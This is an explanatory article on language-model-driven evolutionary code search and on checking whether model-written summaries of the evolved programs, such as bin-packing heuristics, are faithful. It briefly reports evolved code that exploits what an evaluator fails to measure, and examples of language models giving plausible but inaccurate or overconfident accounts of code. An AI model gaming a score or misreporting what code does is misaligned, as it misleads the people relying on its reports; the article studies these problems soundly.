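# Language-model summaries of evolved algorithms and how their faithfulness is checked

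## What evolved algorithms are and what a faithful summary of one would be

An evolved program is produced by an automatic search that repeatedly edits earlier programs and keeps the versions that score well. In the best-known systems since 2023, large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write the edits. Some of the finished programs beat anything people had written for the same task. Because nobody designed these programs as a whole, researchers now also ask language models to explain them in plain language. Such an explanation is a summary, whether it is one sentence or a full report. People want summaries so that they can trust a program, repair it or apply its idea to another problem, and a summary that misdescribes the code doesn't help with any of these.

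### The search loop

Google DeepMind's FunSearch made this kind of search widely known. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) tried it on problems including the cap set problem. The goal is to find as many points as possible in an n-dimensional grid, with three values per coordinate, so that no three points lie on a line.

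Whoever runs the search supplies a starting program and an evaluator, the code that runs each candidate program and scores it. For cap sets, the score is the size of the set. Most of the starting program stays fixed. This fixed part builds the set greedily, adding the permitted point with the highest priority at each step. The search changes only the short function that computes the priority, which initially returned a constant.

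In each cycle, FunSearch draws two stored programs, sorts them by score and pastes them into a prompt as versions 0 and 1, followed by the empty header of version 2. The language model writes the missing body. The evaluator runs the new program and discards it if it exceeds its time or memory limit or produces invalid output. Otherwise, it adds the program and its score to the database. The published results took on the order of a million samples from the model.

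Selection happens when the system draws programs from the database. FunSearch puts programs with identical scores on every test input into one cluster, and picks cluster *i* with probability

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the cluster's score and T is a "temperature": the lower it is, the more the draw leans towards high scores. Within the chosen cluster, shorter programs have better odds. To preserve variety, the system keeps several separate populations, or islands. Every four hours it wipes the worse half of them and restarts each with the best program from one of the survivors.

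AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, applies this loop to a wider range of programs. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines at most. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports evolving programs of up to hundreds of lines, in any language, using thousands of model samples rather than millions. The model usually returns an edit, which consists of an exact passage from the parent program and its replacement. One AlphaEvolve run found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which had stood for 56 years. Another produced a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

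A lineage is the chain of ancestors and edits that leads from the starting program to the final one. It can be short. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) collected 121 runs of 100 steps each from four such systems. The median depth of the winning lineage was six on mathematical tasks and four on programming-contest problems, so most of the search went into branches that did not lead to the final program.

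By late 2026 these systems are working engineering tools. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists chip design, database storage and the correction of DNA-sequencing errors among the uses. Any Google Cloud customer has been able to run the system since July, as Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*. Research has meanwhile moved towards longer-lived agents. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) presents a search in which persistent agents design and run experiments. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) pair teams of agents with machine-checked proof in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*. A proof can establish that a program meets its specification, but a reader may still not understand the idea that makes the program work.

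### Why the finished code needs explaining

The loop reliably rewards only the score. FunSearch prefers shorter programs, but only among those that score the same on every test input. AlphaEvolve lets users add a language model's rating of simplicity as another score, but this is optional. So a clumsy edit that raises the score stays in, and there is little pressure to remove a useless line that doesn't lower it.

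Novikov and colleagues give a good example of an evolved algorithm. They print the full difference between a starting program for the matrix-multiplication search and a descendant 15 edits later. The descendant adds random noise at three points, a clipping threshold that rises and falls in cycles, and several new penalty terms. It has thirteen adjustable settings, up from two. According to one comment in the code, a smaller starting scale is better. The next comment describes a slight increase, but the code below them multiplies the scale by 0.2. The second comment may be left over from an edit that raised an even smaller factor, but the printed code alone isn't enough to tell.

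Pelleriti and colleagues measured the build-up. Over 59 mathematical runs, the number of numeric constants in the best program grew by a median factor of 1.7, and its length by about a third. Across all the runs, roughly 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The most common type of edit was adjusting constants. But the build-up is not inevitable. Neither length nor constants grew much on the contest problems, where the starting programs were already large. Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026) evolved algorithms for cosmology in *MadEvolve* and found that prompting for fewer than ten parameters barely reduced performance.

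Evolved code can be readable, but someone can follow every line and still miss the strategy. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", which is fair when the comparison is a bare list of numbers, as theirs is. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule fits in a few lines, and Novikov and colleagues give interpretability as one reason for choosing it over a deep-learning alternative. However, in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) examined several evolved programs for packing items into bins and judged them human-readable but largely opaque even to specialists.

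Users have the same problem. In *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026), eight engineers and researchers explored a run of 50 programs and consistently reported that code and scores did not convey the strategy behind each program. One of the paper's authors, an experienced user of these tools, routinely pasted code into ChatGPT and asked for the algorithmic idea. Part of the problem is what the systems store. According to *SeaEvo* (2026), most of them represent the state of the search mainly as programs and numerical scores, with no explicit description of strategy.

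The score can also be misleading. InfoQ (2026) warns that any property the evaluator doesn't measure can be exploited, for example by code that is fast but subtly wrong in ways the tests don't catch. An accurate description of what the program does is one of the few ways to notice such problems before the program is used.

### Two meanings of "distillation"

Researchers sometimes call writing such accounts "knowledge distillation", which is confusing because the phrase already has another meaning in machine learning. It means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another, so that the trained model performs nearly as well with less computation. Novikov and colleagues use the word in this sense when they propose distilling AlphaEvolve's improvement over its underlying language models into the next generation of those models.

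In the sense that matters for summaries, distillation means turning a program, or the record of a search, into statements that people can understand and reuse. *SEDIMA* (Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) comes close to this with a system that "distills" raw search records into natural-language insights, although its main reader is the model that writes the next edits. Failures are harder to detect here than when one model is distilled into another, because a student model can take the same tests as its teacher, while a paragraph of English has no output to score. Somebody has to work out what the paragraph implies about the program and check whether it is true.

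### Faithful and plausible, intended and actual

The vocabulary for judging such text comes from research on explaining neural networks. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In the same way, a summary of a program is faithful if its statements are true of the program as it runs, and plausible if a knowledgeable reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is true.

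With code, a convincing falsehood often starts from a difference between intended and actual behaviour. Intended behaviour is what the names, the comments, the prompt or a familiar pattern suggest the code should do. Actual behaviour is what it does when run on the inputs it meets. Three invented lines are enough to show the difference:

```python
def damped_step(step, t):
    decay = 0.99 ** (t // 1000)  # shrink the step as the search goes on
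    return step * decay
```

Here `t` counts iterations, and `//` divides and rounds down. Suppose the evaluator stops every run after 800 iterations. Then `t // 1000` is always 0, `decay` is always 1, and the function returns `step` unchanged. The second line is inert code, meaning that it makes no difference to the output. The summary "The function takes smaller steps as the search proceeds" is therefore false for every run the evaluator has scored, though it is highly plausible because the function's name, the comment and a standard technique in optimisation all point to it.

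Published evolved code contains such mismatches. In the matrix-multiplication program that Novikov and colleagues print, a comment introduces a step that randomly replaces values in the candidate solution to encourage exploration. By then the program has already built the object it compares with the target, so the replaced values never enter the main error term and affect only two penalties that the program computes afterwards.

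Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from their distinction that asking people whether an explanation is good measures plausibility, so it cannot count as a test of faithfulness. They argued partly that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. That argument is weaker for short programs, since a patient reader can trace three lines by hand, but it is stronger for code with hundreds of lines and thirteen interacting settings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still warns that fluent and persuasive explanations can be unfaithful, and it treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

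*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict behaviour on related inputs. Someone who had read only the plausible summary of `damped_step` would wrongly expect a smaller step at iteration 700 than at iteration 7, but would be right to expect one at iteration 5,000. Cases like this are why Jacovi and Goldberg wanted faithfulness measured by degree, allowing for explanations that hold for some inputs and fail for others. They thought a strictly faithful explanation would probably never be found.

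### Four kinds of statement

The example also shows that "is this summary true?" is too coarse a question. Deleting the `decay` line and returning `step` directly doesn't change the result of any 800-iteration run, even though the two functions are mathematically different. Whether a summary is right to say that the steps shrink therefore depends on whether it is describing the function or the runs. Summaries of evolved programs mix four kinds of statement, and each needs its own check.

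| Kind of statement | Example for `damped_step` | Verdict | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the code computes | It multiplies the step by 0.99 for every full 1,000 iterations | True | Reading the code, proving the claim, or running the code on freely chosen inputs |
| What it does on the inputs it meets | It returns the step unchanged | True | Recording the values during the evaluator's own runs |
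| Why it scores better | The shrinking step raises the score | False | Ablation: removing the part and scoring the program again |
| What general principle it shows | Searches do better with smaller steps towards the end | Perhaps true, but this program is no evidence for it | Applying the principle in new programs and on new problems |

The first two are claims about what a program does, and a careful reader can usually settle them for any particular input by running the program. The third is a causal claim, and the same facts about the code can be consistent with competing versions of it. Pelleriti and colleagues note that a score can rise because of new algorithmic structure, better constants in an old strategy, a recombination of ideas the model had already learned, or overfitting to the evaluator. A summary could describe every line correctly and still name the wrong cause. Herrmann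 and Pallez first establish what a bin-packing program does, then offer their explanations of its advantage as hypotheses.

They also set a demanding standard for the fourth kind. They call an idea scientifically interesting if it gives insight into why a method works, people can communicate it without the generated code, and it could guide new methods outside the setting in which the search ran.

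FunSearch's mathematical work includes an example of checking such an idea. One evolved program built an admissible set, a structure that mathematicians use to combine small cap sets into large ones, and this raised the best lower bound on the cap set capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the code and noticed that it handled the twelve coordinates in four groups of three. That observation was about what the code computes, so they also checked its output and confirmed that the set stays the same when the coordinates within any one group rotate. They then inferred a principle, that symmetric sets are a good place to look, and tested it by searching only symmetric sets. That space is much smaller, so the search could reach higher dimensions, and the bound rose to 2.2202.

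## A worked example: describing evolved bin-packing programs

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also ran FunSearch on bin packing, the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and the program must place each one before it sees the next. The resulting programs are short enough to follow by hand, and people outside the team have since analyzed them in detail, so they are a good example for showing what an accurate description looks like.

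People usually tackle online bin packing with simple rules called heuristics. FirstFit puts each item in the first bin with enough room. BestFit puts it in the bin with the least free space that can still hold it. Both fit a general scheme in which a priority function scores every bin that has room. The item goes into the bin with the highest score, or the earliest such bin if several tie. As with cap sets, FunSearch evolved only the priority function, this time starting from BestFit.

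### What c12 does

The program that Herrmann and Pallez call c12 evolved on 20 random sequences of 120 items. The bins hold 150 units, and item sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. With its variables renamed, c12 scores a bin like this:

```python
def score(free, item):
    gap = free - item          # space left after placing the item
    if gap <= 2:    return 4
    elif gap <= 3:  return 3
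    elif gap <= 5:  return 2
    elif gap <= 7:  return 1
    elif gap <= 9:  return 0.9
    elif gap <= 12: return 0.95
    elif gap <= 15: return 0.97
    elif gap <= 18: return 0.98
    elif gap <= 20: return 0.98
    elif gap <= 21: return 0.98
    else:           return 0.99
```

Suppose an item of 60 arrives, and four bins have 64, 75, 90 and 150 units free, in that order. The last bin is empty. Placing the item would leave gaps of 4, 15, 30 and 90, which score 2, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.99. So c12 uses the bin with 64 free, as BestFit would. Without that bin, BestFit would use the next tightest, which has 75 free. c12 would use the bin with 90 free, because it scores higher than the bin with 75 free and comes before the empty bin, which has the same score.

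The same thing happens with every item. As Herrmann and Pallez point out, an empty bin is always available. Even the largest item leaves 50 units free in an empty bin, so some bin always scores at least 0.99. A bin with a gap of more than 7 and at most 21 scores 0.98 or less, so it is never chosen. Someone reading the code might well write that c12 prefers the larger of two gaps in this range, because the scores rise from 0.9 to 0.98 as the gap grows. That description matches the scores, but the difference never affects where an item is placed.

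Herrmann and Pallez conclude that the five branches with thresholds from 9 to 20 are useless and can be removed. Removing them is safe only because the branch for 21 remains. Without the five, gaps from 8 to 20 fall through to that branch, which returns 0.98, so those bins still lose. If that branch were also deleted, the same gaps would reach the last line and score 0.99. In the example, the bins with 75, 90 and 150 free would then tie, and c12 would choose the one with 75.

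Deleting the six branches one at a time would hide this, because five of the deletions change nothing and deleting the branch for 21 affects only gaps of exactly 21. Deleting all six at once turns c12 into a different heuristic, which falls back on FirstFit whenever it can't find a tight fit.

### Three descriptions of the same program

c12 passes over the bin with 75 free for an emptier one, so it would be false to summarise it as "prefers fuller bins". A model or a hurried person might still give that summary, since the search started from BestFit and the top four branches reward tight fits.

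Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe several of their bin-packing programs together. They write that these programs put an item in the fullest bin that can hold it "only if the fit is very tight", and otherwise typically in one that would leave more space. This description is true of c12 but imprecise. A very tight fit could mean a gap of 3 or a gap of 12, and a reader can't tell which of the roomier bins gets the item.

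For whole-number sizes, the exact rule starts with the bins where the gap would be 7 or less. It sorts them into groups with gaps of 0 to 2, 3, 4 to 5, and 6 to 7, then picks the earliest bin in the tightest non-empty group. If no bin qualifies, it picks the earliest bin where the gap would be 22 or more, which may mean opening a new one.

The table compares what c12 does with an item of 60 with what a reader of each looser description would expect.

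| Free space in each bin, in order | c12's choice | Expected from "prefers fuller bins" | Expected from "only if the fit is very tight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 75, 90, 150 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 75, 90, 150 | 90 | 75 | Probably 90 or 150 |
| 75, 150 | 150 (a new bin) | 75 | Probably 150 |
| 62, 60, 150 | 62 | 60 | 60 |

In the last row, c12 passes over a perfect fit because gaps of 2 and 0 both score 4 and the earlier bin wins the tie. Experts can get details like this wrong. Herrmann and Pallez first write that c12 takes the fullest of the tightly fitting bins, and only later mention that it treats gaps of 4 and 5 alike. They also say "below 7" in one place, although the code accepts a gap of exactly 7.

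These slips barely affect the score. To check, Herrmann and Pallez wrote a smoothed version of c12 that uses BestFit for the tight fits and FirstFit for gaps above 21. It needed the same number of bins as c12 on 68.8% of the test sequences and differed by one bin on the rest. A summary that ignores the ties is therefore good enough for reusing the idea, but not for predicting individual placements.

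### Why c12 scores well

Over 1,000 sequences of 500 items, c12 beat BestFit by an average of 2.0%. The exact rule doesn't explain why, but Herrmann and Pallez offer two complementary hypotheses.

No item is smaller than 20 units, so a bin with less than 20 units free is effectively closed and its remaining space is wasted. It is therefore better to close a bin only when little space is left. Gaps of 20 and 21 units are nearly as bad, since only one or two of the 81 possible item sizes would fit.

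The other hypothesis is that the sequence has to be long enough for the bins c12 leaves open to fill up. With fewer than 90 items, c12 did worse than BestFit on average. The original results also fit this hypothesis. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested c12 on four standard benchmark sets, OR1 to OR4, each with more items than the last, and measured the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. From OR1 to OR4, this excess fell from 5.30% to 2.47% for c12, but only from 5.81% to 4.94% for BestFit.

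*AgenticEvolve*, which used the same task, provides newer evidence for the hypothesis about small gaps. Before writing its first program, one of the agents ran BestFit on 400 sequences it had generated. Bins with less than 20 units free accounted for 58% of the wasted space. The agent also estimated how much space a bin would end up wasting, based on its current free space. For bins with more than 20 units free, the estimate was mostly between 7 and 11 units.

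That last figure may explain c12's cut-off at 7. If an open bin will probably waste 7 to 11 units anyway, closing it with 5 left wastes less than expected, while closing it with 15 left wastes more. But the agent made its estimate under a different rule, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement with c12. The programs these runs produced are also better than c12, with a mean excess on OR1 between 2.9% and 4.1%, depending on the language model.

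Any claim that c12 beats BestFit also needs to specify which items were packed. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) ran ten heuristics on 6,064 instances from twelve datasets. BestFit came first overall and c12 came second, without winning any dataset outright. The exact rule may explain why c12 stayed close to BestFit. In nine of the twelve datasets, the bins hold 1,000 units or more, so gaps of 21 or less should be rarer and c12 should behave much more like FirstFit, itself a decent heuristic.

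### Where reading the code stops helping

FunSearch evolved another program, c14, for bins of 100 units and a different mix of items. Their sizes follow a Weibull distribution with shape 3 and scale 45, a lopsided bell curve that peaks near 40 and produces few small items. On sequences of 5,000 such items, Romera-Paredes and colleagues report an excess of 0.68%, against 3.98% for BestFit. The code is much shorter than c12:

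```python
score = (free - max(free))**2 / item + free**2 / item**2 + free**2 / item**3
score[free > item] *= -1
score[1:] -= score[:-1]
```

`free` lists the free space in every bin that can hold the item. The first line computes a number for each bin, which in practice is almost always smaller for emptier bins. The second line makes that number negative unless the item fits perfectly. If the program ended there, it would be easy to describe. It would use a perfect fit if there were one and otherwise open a new bin.

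The third line then takes each bin's score and subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list. Herrmann and Pallez think the program can't be interpreted from the code alone past this point. A bin now scores well if it is fairly empty and the previous bin is fairly full, which has no obvious connection to packing.

For example, suppose an item of size 50 arrives when three bins have 70, 90 and 100 units free, in that order. c14's final scores are about −20.0, 14.7 and 1.2, so it puts the item in the bin with 90 free. If the first two bins are swapped, the scores in the new order become −5.3, −14.7 and 15.9, and c14 puts the item in the empty bin, which has 100 free, even though the item and the bins are the same as before.

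Herrmann and Pallez therefore ran experiments, and they say they report only the successful ones. They gave c14 a sequence of 50,000 items and compared each decision with that of WorstFit, a heuristic that uses the emptiest bin already in use. When neither opened a new bin, the two usually agreed. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit could still use an old one.

So they looked at those cases and measured how much space WorstFit's choice would have left. It was usually about 20 units or less. From this they worked out an approximate rule:

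1. If a bin fits the item perfectly, use it.
2. Otherwise, use the emptiest open bin, provided that it would still have more than about 20 units free afterwards.
3. Otherwise, open a new bin.

c14 uses the same strategy as c12, with different details. Its threshold of 21 was read off the measurements and appears nowhere in its code. The threshold makes sense because a gap of 20 is hard to fill when only 8.4% of items in this distribution are smaller than that, according to *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, a set of workshop slides by Herrmann and Pallez (2025).

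Herrmann and Pallez say their rule is only approximate, and the small case shows one reason. The rule ignores the order of the bins, so it sends the item of 50 to the bin with 90 free both times, which is wrong the second time. The rule describes a tendency in c14's behaviour on one distribution of items, and c14 performs very badly on others. Sim and colleagues ranked it last of the ten heuristics, with an average excess almost 20 times BestFit's.

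### A program with a misleading comment

Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Heuristics*, evolved a program for the same Weibull items, using a system in which the language model writes a short description of each idea along with the code. On sequences of 1,000 items, its excess was 2.24%, against 3.78% for c14. For an item of size s, a bin with f units free and a gap of g = f − s, the score is

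f / ((e^g + 0.7) · e^g) + (s / f) · √g + 0.3

except that 0.8 replaces the 0.3 when g is more than three times s.

Herrmann and Pallez find this program less opaque than c14, because a bin's neighbours no longer matter, but still largely hard to explain. Working through the terms partly explains it. The first term is large for a perfect fit and close to zero once the gap reaches 3 or 4. The second grows until the gap is as large as the item, then shrinks. For an item of 50, gaps of 0, 1, 10 and 40 score about 29.7, 6.8, 2.9 and 3.8. The program therefore follows the familiar strategy of accepting a nearly perfect fit and otherwise preferring a large gap to a small one.

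The replacement of 0.3 by 0.8 is odder. According to the comment beside it, its purpose is "to penalize large bins". All the bins have the same capacity, so "large" must mean having a lot of free space. But the item goes into the bin with the highest score, so the extra half point is a reward. For an item of size 20, for example, bins with 40 and 90 units free score 2.54 and 2.66, so the item goes into the emptier one. Without the extra half point, the emptier bin would score 2.16 and lose. In this example the line does the opposite of what the comment describes, although it can only change the choice of bin for items smaller than 25.

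The program's own description doesn't help either. It describes the heuristic as a "weighted average of the utilization ratio, dynamic adjustment, and an exponentially decaying factor", but the code adds its terms without averaging them. A reader who has seen the formula can match these phrases to parts of it, but nobody could use the phrases alone to decide where to put an item.

### A simpler heuristic with two parameters

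Herrmann and Pallez used what they had learned to design a new family of heuristics with two thresholds, a and b. If placing the item would leave a gap of at most a in some bin, the item goes into the bin where the gap would be smallest. Otherwise, the algorithm applies an ordinary heuristic, such as FirstFit or WorstFit, to the bins where the gap would be at least about b. If there are none, the item goes into a new bin.

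For c12's items, the best version used FirstFit with a = 5 and b = 24. It beat c12 by 0.71% on average and BestFit by 2.71%. For the Weibull items, the best version used WorstFit with a = 1 and b = 21. It beat c14 by 0.12%, the program from *Evolution of Heuristics* by 0.15% and BestFit by 3.39%. All the experiments, including the search for good thresholds, finished within minutes on a laptop.

These margins over the evolved programs are small, but two numbers were enough to match the programs. The new heuristics also did well on other uniform and Weibull distributions, though that comparison is less fair because Herrmann and Pallez chose new thresholds for each distribution while c12 and c14 kept their old constants. The family shares c12's weakness on short sequences. In a bad case, it can use c/(c − b) times as many bins as necessary, where c is the capacity. With c = 150 and b = 24,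 that is about 19% too many.

Knowing which parts of c12 matter seems to make it much easier to improve. Sim and colleagues tried to retune c12's constants with a standard tuning program, which treated c12 as a list of separate conditions. The retuned version was worse than the original and about as good as BestFit. Its excess on OR4 was 5.16%, compared with 2.47% for the original. The tuner had only five training instances, so the poor result may partly be bad luck. Herrmann and Pallez had only two thresholds to set, and they found several combinations that performed about equally well.

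### Are these programs interpretable?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues can cite bin packing as evidence for their claim that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable. They noticed a strategy common to several programs, and their loose description of it fits c12.

Herrmann and Pallez reply that people can read code without understanding it. They consider a program interpretable if people can understand why it behaves as it does and learn something new from it. They borrow a definition from Been Kim and colleagues, who in 2016 called a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". They conclude that nobody reading c14 or the program from *Evolution of Heuristics* would have predicted that it beats BestFit. Understanding c14 took the same kind of experiments as a black box would have needed, so having the code was no advantage.

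That definition doesn't quite match the question they ask. Predicting a method's results could mean predicting where the next item goes, which only requires knowing what the program does, but predicting that it will beat BestFit requires knowing why it scores well. A reader can predict c12's placements after a few minutes of working through it by hand. Anyone can calculate c14's placements too, one at a time, but the calculation gives them no rule to use on the next case. The claim of interpretability is therefore fair for c12 and wrong for c14, even though both came from the same system.

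*VRPAgent* (2025) describes a system that evolves heuristics for planning vehicle routes. Three specialists with between 8 and 18 years of experience in writing heuristics read the system's best programs and assessed separately how readable the code was and whether "we know why this code works well". The researchers call this an informal exercise and admit that they can't fully explain the programs' performance.

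Herrmann and Pallez also looked for papers that used the ideas in FunSearch's bin-packing programs. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper, and 91 of those mentioned bin packing. Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the evolved heuristics themselves, and they take this as a bad sign for interpretability. This is weak evidence, because other researchers may just not have been interested. By Herrmann and Pallez's own account, hardly anyone had studied these particular item distributions before.

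Herrmann and Pallez also became more critical over time. In their July 2025 slides, they called the programs "indeed (not that easily ?) interpretable", provided that a human expert does the work. In the final paper, they write that the patterns they found are not explicitly encoded in the programs. That is true of c14's threshold of 21, but 7 and 21 appear explicitly in c12's code. They concede that FunSearch may have helped them in another way, since it is easier to find a better heuristic than BestFit once you know that one exists.

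## How a model writes a report on a finished program

Herrmann and Pallez worked out what c12 and c14 do by reading the code and running experiments. Several systems now give this job to a language model as soon as the search ends. How accurate the model can be depends largely on its input, which in most of these systems is little more than the code.

### From the search record to a report

Li and colleagues built MadEvolve to evolve algorithms for cosmology, and they describe each stage of its report writing. They ran it four times on three problems, for between 233 and 1,165 generations, and it produced a report on each run. They say comparable open-source systems produce only code, scores and displays such as family trees.

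The first stage traces the best program's lineage. For every program, the database stores the generation number, the score, the name of the model that proposed it and the edit that produced it. MadEvolve follows this record back from the best program to the starting one, and the report lists the path with the change in score at each step. A reader can see whether progress was gradual or came in a few jumps. Li and colleagues say this also makes it possible to attribute particular innovations to particular steps.

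Attributing a higher score to a particular change needs some care. One edit can contain several changes, and by default about 30% of MadEvolve's edits are complete rewrites. The system also tunes a program's numerical parameters before scoring it. In one of the cosmology tasks, the tuning typically takes 30 to 50 steps to converge but is limited to 20 per evaluation, and descendants inherit the tuned values. A descendant could therefore score higher just because its parameters have had more tuning.

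In the second stage, a language model compares the starting program with the final one. It receives the complete code of both programs and a table of their scores. A replaceable component called a domain adapter adds scientific background to the prompt. The model's task is to identify the key changes and suggest a physical reason for each.

One task is to reconstruct how matter was distributed in the early universe from where it is now. The adapter for this task describes how gravity displaces matter and how structures of different sizes influence each other. With this background, the model can connect a few lines of tensor algebra to a known gravitational effect. Li and colleagues say such connections distinguish the reports from generic descriptions of code differences.

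The third stage combines everything into a document with eight parts. It includes an executive summary, the score tables, the run's settings, separate analyses of the two programs, a list of improvements with their justifications, and an assessment of whether the new method is scientifically valid and likely to generalise. The document ends with the full code of both programs, so a reader can check any statement about the code.

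Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the reports. It was also one of the seven models that wrote the edits, and it wrote the most, 619 of 2,126. In one run it also wrote the winning program. This overlap could help it identify an idea in the code, but could also lead it to repeat the reasoning behind the original edit even when the edit does something else.

### What kinds of statement a report contains

One run started from a strong existing reconstruction method and raised the score, a correlation with the true early distribution, from 0.933 to 0.959. The report on this run contains all four kinds of statement found in summaries of evolved programs.

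According to the report, the final program has a "gate" that prevents any change to the largest structures. This claim about what the code computes fits the measurements, since the old and new methods perform identically at those scales. The report also describes corrections that target dense regions and leave empty ones relatively untouched. This claim concerns the program's behaviour on actual inputs, and recording the size of the correction in each region would show whether it is true.

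Other sentences contain stronger claims. One correction is described as being there "to capture non-Gaussian features generated by gravity", which is a claim about why the program scores well. The report also describes the treatment of dense regions as a nuance that standard methods rarely have. That is a claim about the research literature, so two programs and a table of scores can't support it. Although the model was prompted for hypotheses, it wrote all of this in the same confident tone.

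The choice of which program to describe also matters, as the report on another run shows. The task was to recover parts of a radio map that foreground emission had hidden. The highest-scoring program had 64 adjustable parameters, but the report's main analysis covers a program from generation 52 that has nine, reaches 99.8% of the best score and runs three times as fast. The smaller program is presumably much easier to describe correctly.

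Li and colleagues write that the reports "substantially accelerated" their own understanding and helped them tell meaningful innovations from possible overfitting. They give no measurement of this. They also mention shortcomings, which they blame on the limited reasoning of current models. They publish comments by a human expert who reviewed each report and the final code.

### What the code doesn't show

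In the steps that Li and colleagues describe, the model that writes the comparison doesn't run the final program. Their list of its inputs doesn't include intermediate values from a run or ablation results. It also omits the lineage, so the report may include score changes that didn't inform its explanation.

Suppose a pipeline like this received BestFit as the starting program, c12 as the final one, some background on bin packing and a table showing c12's advantage. The model could list c12's thresholds correctly. But to discover that c12 never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units, it would also need to know the bin capacity, the largest item size and that an empty bin is always available. These facts are in the code that runs c12 and supplies the items, not in c12 itself. MadEvolve likewise keeps its evaluator in a separate file, which is not on the list of inputs.

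For c14, even the evaluator's code might not be enough, since its threshold came to light only in experiments.

An example from genetic programming shows how a summary can go wrong when the model has only a formula to read. Genetic programming is an older search method that evolves formulas by recombining and altering them at random, without a language model. The formulas tend to grow large and deeply nested. Researchers have mostly tried to prevent this by penalising size, limiting depth or allowing only formulas with a readable structure.

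Using a language model to explain the finished formulas is a more recent idea. *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) lists explanation among the roles that earlier work gave language models in evolutionary search, alongside writing candidates and producing edits.

EvoSpeak evolves rules for scheduling factory jobs that arrive unpredictably. Each rule is a formula that computes a priority from quantities such as queue length and processing time. Before the search, ChatGPT analyses existing formulas and writes new ones for the search to start from. The prompt for this step contains a description of the problem, the existing formulas and the meaning of each abbreviation. After the search, ChatGPT turns the best formula into prose.

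Xu and colleagues print an example of ChatGPT's analysis. It describes one existing formula as balancing "waiting time, job weight, and remaining work". Part of that formula is

min( (MWT − W) · (max(MWT, WKR) + W + TIS), min(NPT, W) · (NIQ − NIQ) )

where MWT is the time a machine has been waiting and W is the job's weight. The second product is always 0, because NIQ − NIQ is 0. If the machine has been waiting for longer than W, the first product is positive, so the minimum is 0 as well.

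MWT appears nowhere else in the formula. Waiting time therefore matters only when it is smaller than the job's weight, which in these experiments is 1, 2 or 4. Beyond that, the priority is the same whether the machine has been idle for 5 time units or 500. The description is mostly wrong about how the rule behaves, though it is plausible because the formula contains the waiting time.

ChatGPT also points out that the queue-length variables appear often and concludes that the rules steer work away from overloaded machines. How often a variable appears is weak evidence of its influence when some of the appearances cancel out.

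Xu and colleagues planned to assess the explanations for clarity, usefulness and fidelity to the underlying logic, but they report no results for this. They do report that starting the search from ChatGPT's new formulas produced significantly better schedules in three of six single-objective scenarios and made no significant difference in the other three. This doesn't show that the explanations were accurate, because ChatGPT was given the old formulas and could reuse their parts whether or not it had described them correctly.

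### Asking only for what the code does

MadEvolve's prompt invites speculation about physical causes. *InferenceEvolve* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) used a much stricter prompt. The system evolves programs that estimate causal effects from data, such as how much a training scheme raises earnings.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote one paragraph on each of 172 finished programs, in the style of a paper's methods section. Of these programs, 28 were baselines that a language model had written without any evolution, 96 had evolved against the true answers, and 48 had evolved against a substitute score designed for situations where nobody knows the true answer.

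The models were instructed to "describe only what the code actually implements" and not to speculate, narrate the code line by line or comment on missing steps. Each prompt contained the full program, the name of the dataset and a label for the program's source. The template has no field for scores or lineage, so the models had no results to explain.

This instruction confines the paragraph to what the code computes, which is the easiest kind of statement to check. But a model could follow it exactly and still describe inert code, such as the decay in the `damped_step` function from the first section, which never affects a scored run. The ban on mentioning missing steps could also hide something important. For example, a reader of c12 might want to know that it doesn't treat a perfect fit specially.

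Wang and colleagues used only the length of the paragraphs, as a rough measure of how complicated each program's method was, so the paragraphs didn't need to be accurate. The median length was 172.5 words for the baselines, 263 for programs evolved against the true answers and 279.5 for those evolved against the substitute score. The programs also got longer in that order, from 54 lines to 104 and 119.5. If the source label revealed which programs had evolved, it may also have led the model to write longer descriptions of them.

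The same three models also classified each program by method and listed its new components. Two graduate students with expertise in causal inference checked these results for invented or biased content, but Wang and colleagues report no such review of the paragraphs. Even naming a method can be difficult. All three models agreed on the broad family for 84 of the 96 programs evolved against the true answers, but on the closest published method for only 42.

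### Letting the model run experiments

*ResearchEVO* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a complete research paper about the best program it has evolved. The paper calls this approach "post-hoc rationalization" because the writing phase plays no part in designing the algorithm.

The system first collects related papers. A language model then proposes ways to analyse the program, such as ablations or comparisons with existing methods, and writes a script for each. The system runs the scripts and returns any errors to the model, which has up to three rewrites to fix them. The model writes the methodology section directly from the code and draws on passages from the collected papers for the introduction and related-work review. The system checks that every citation refers to a paper in the collection.

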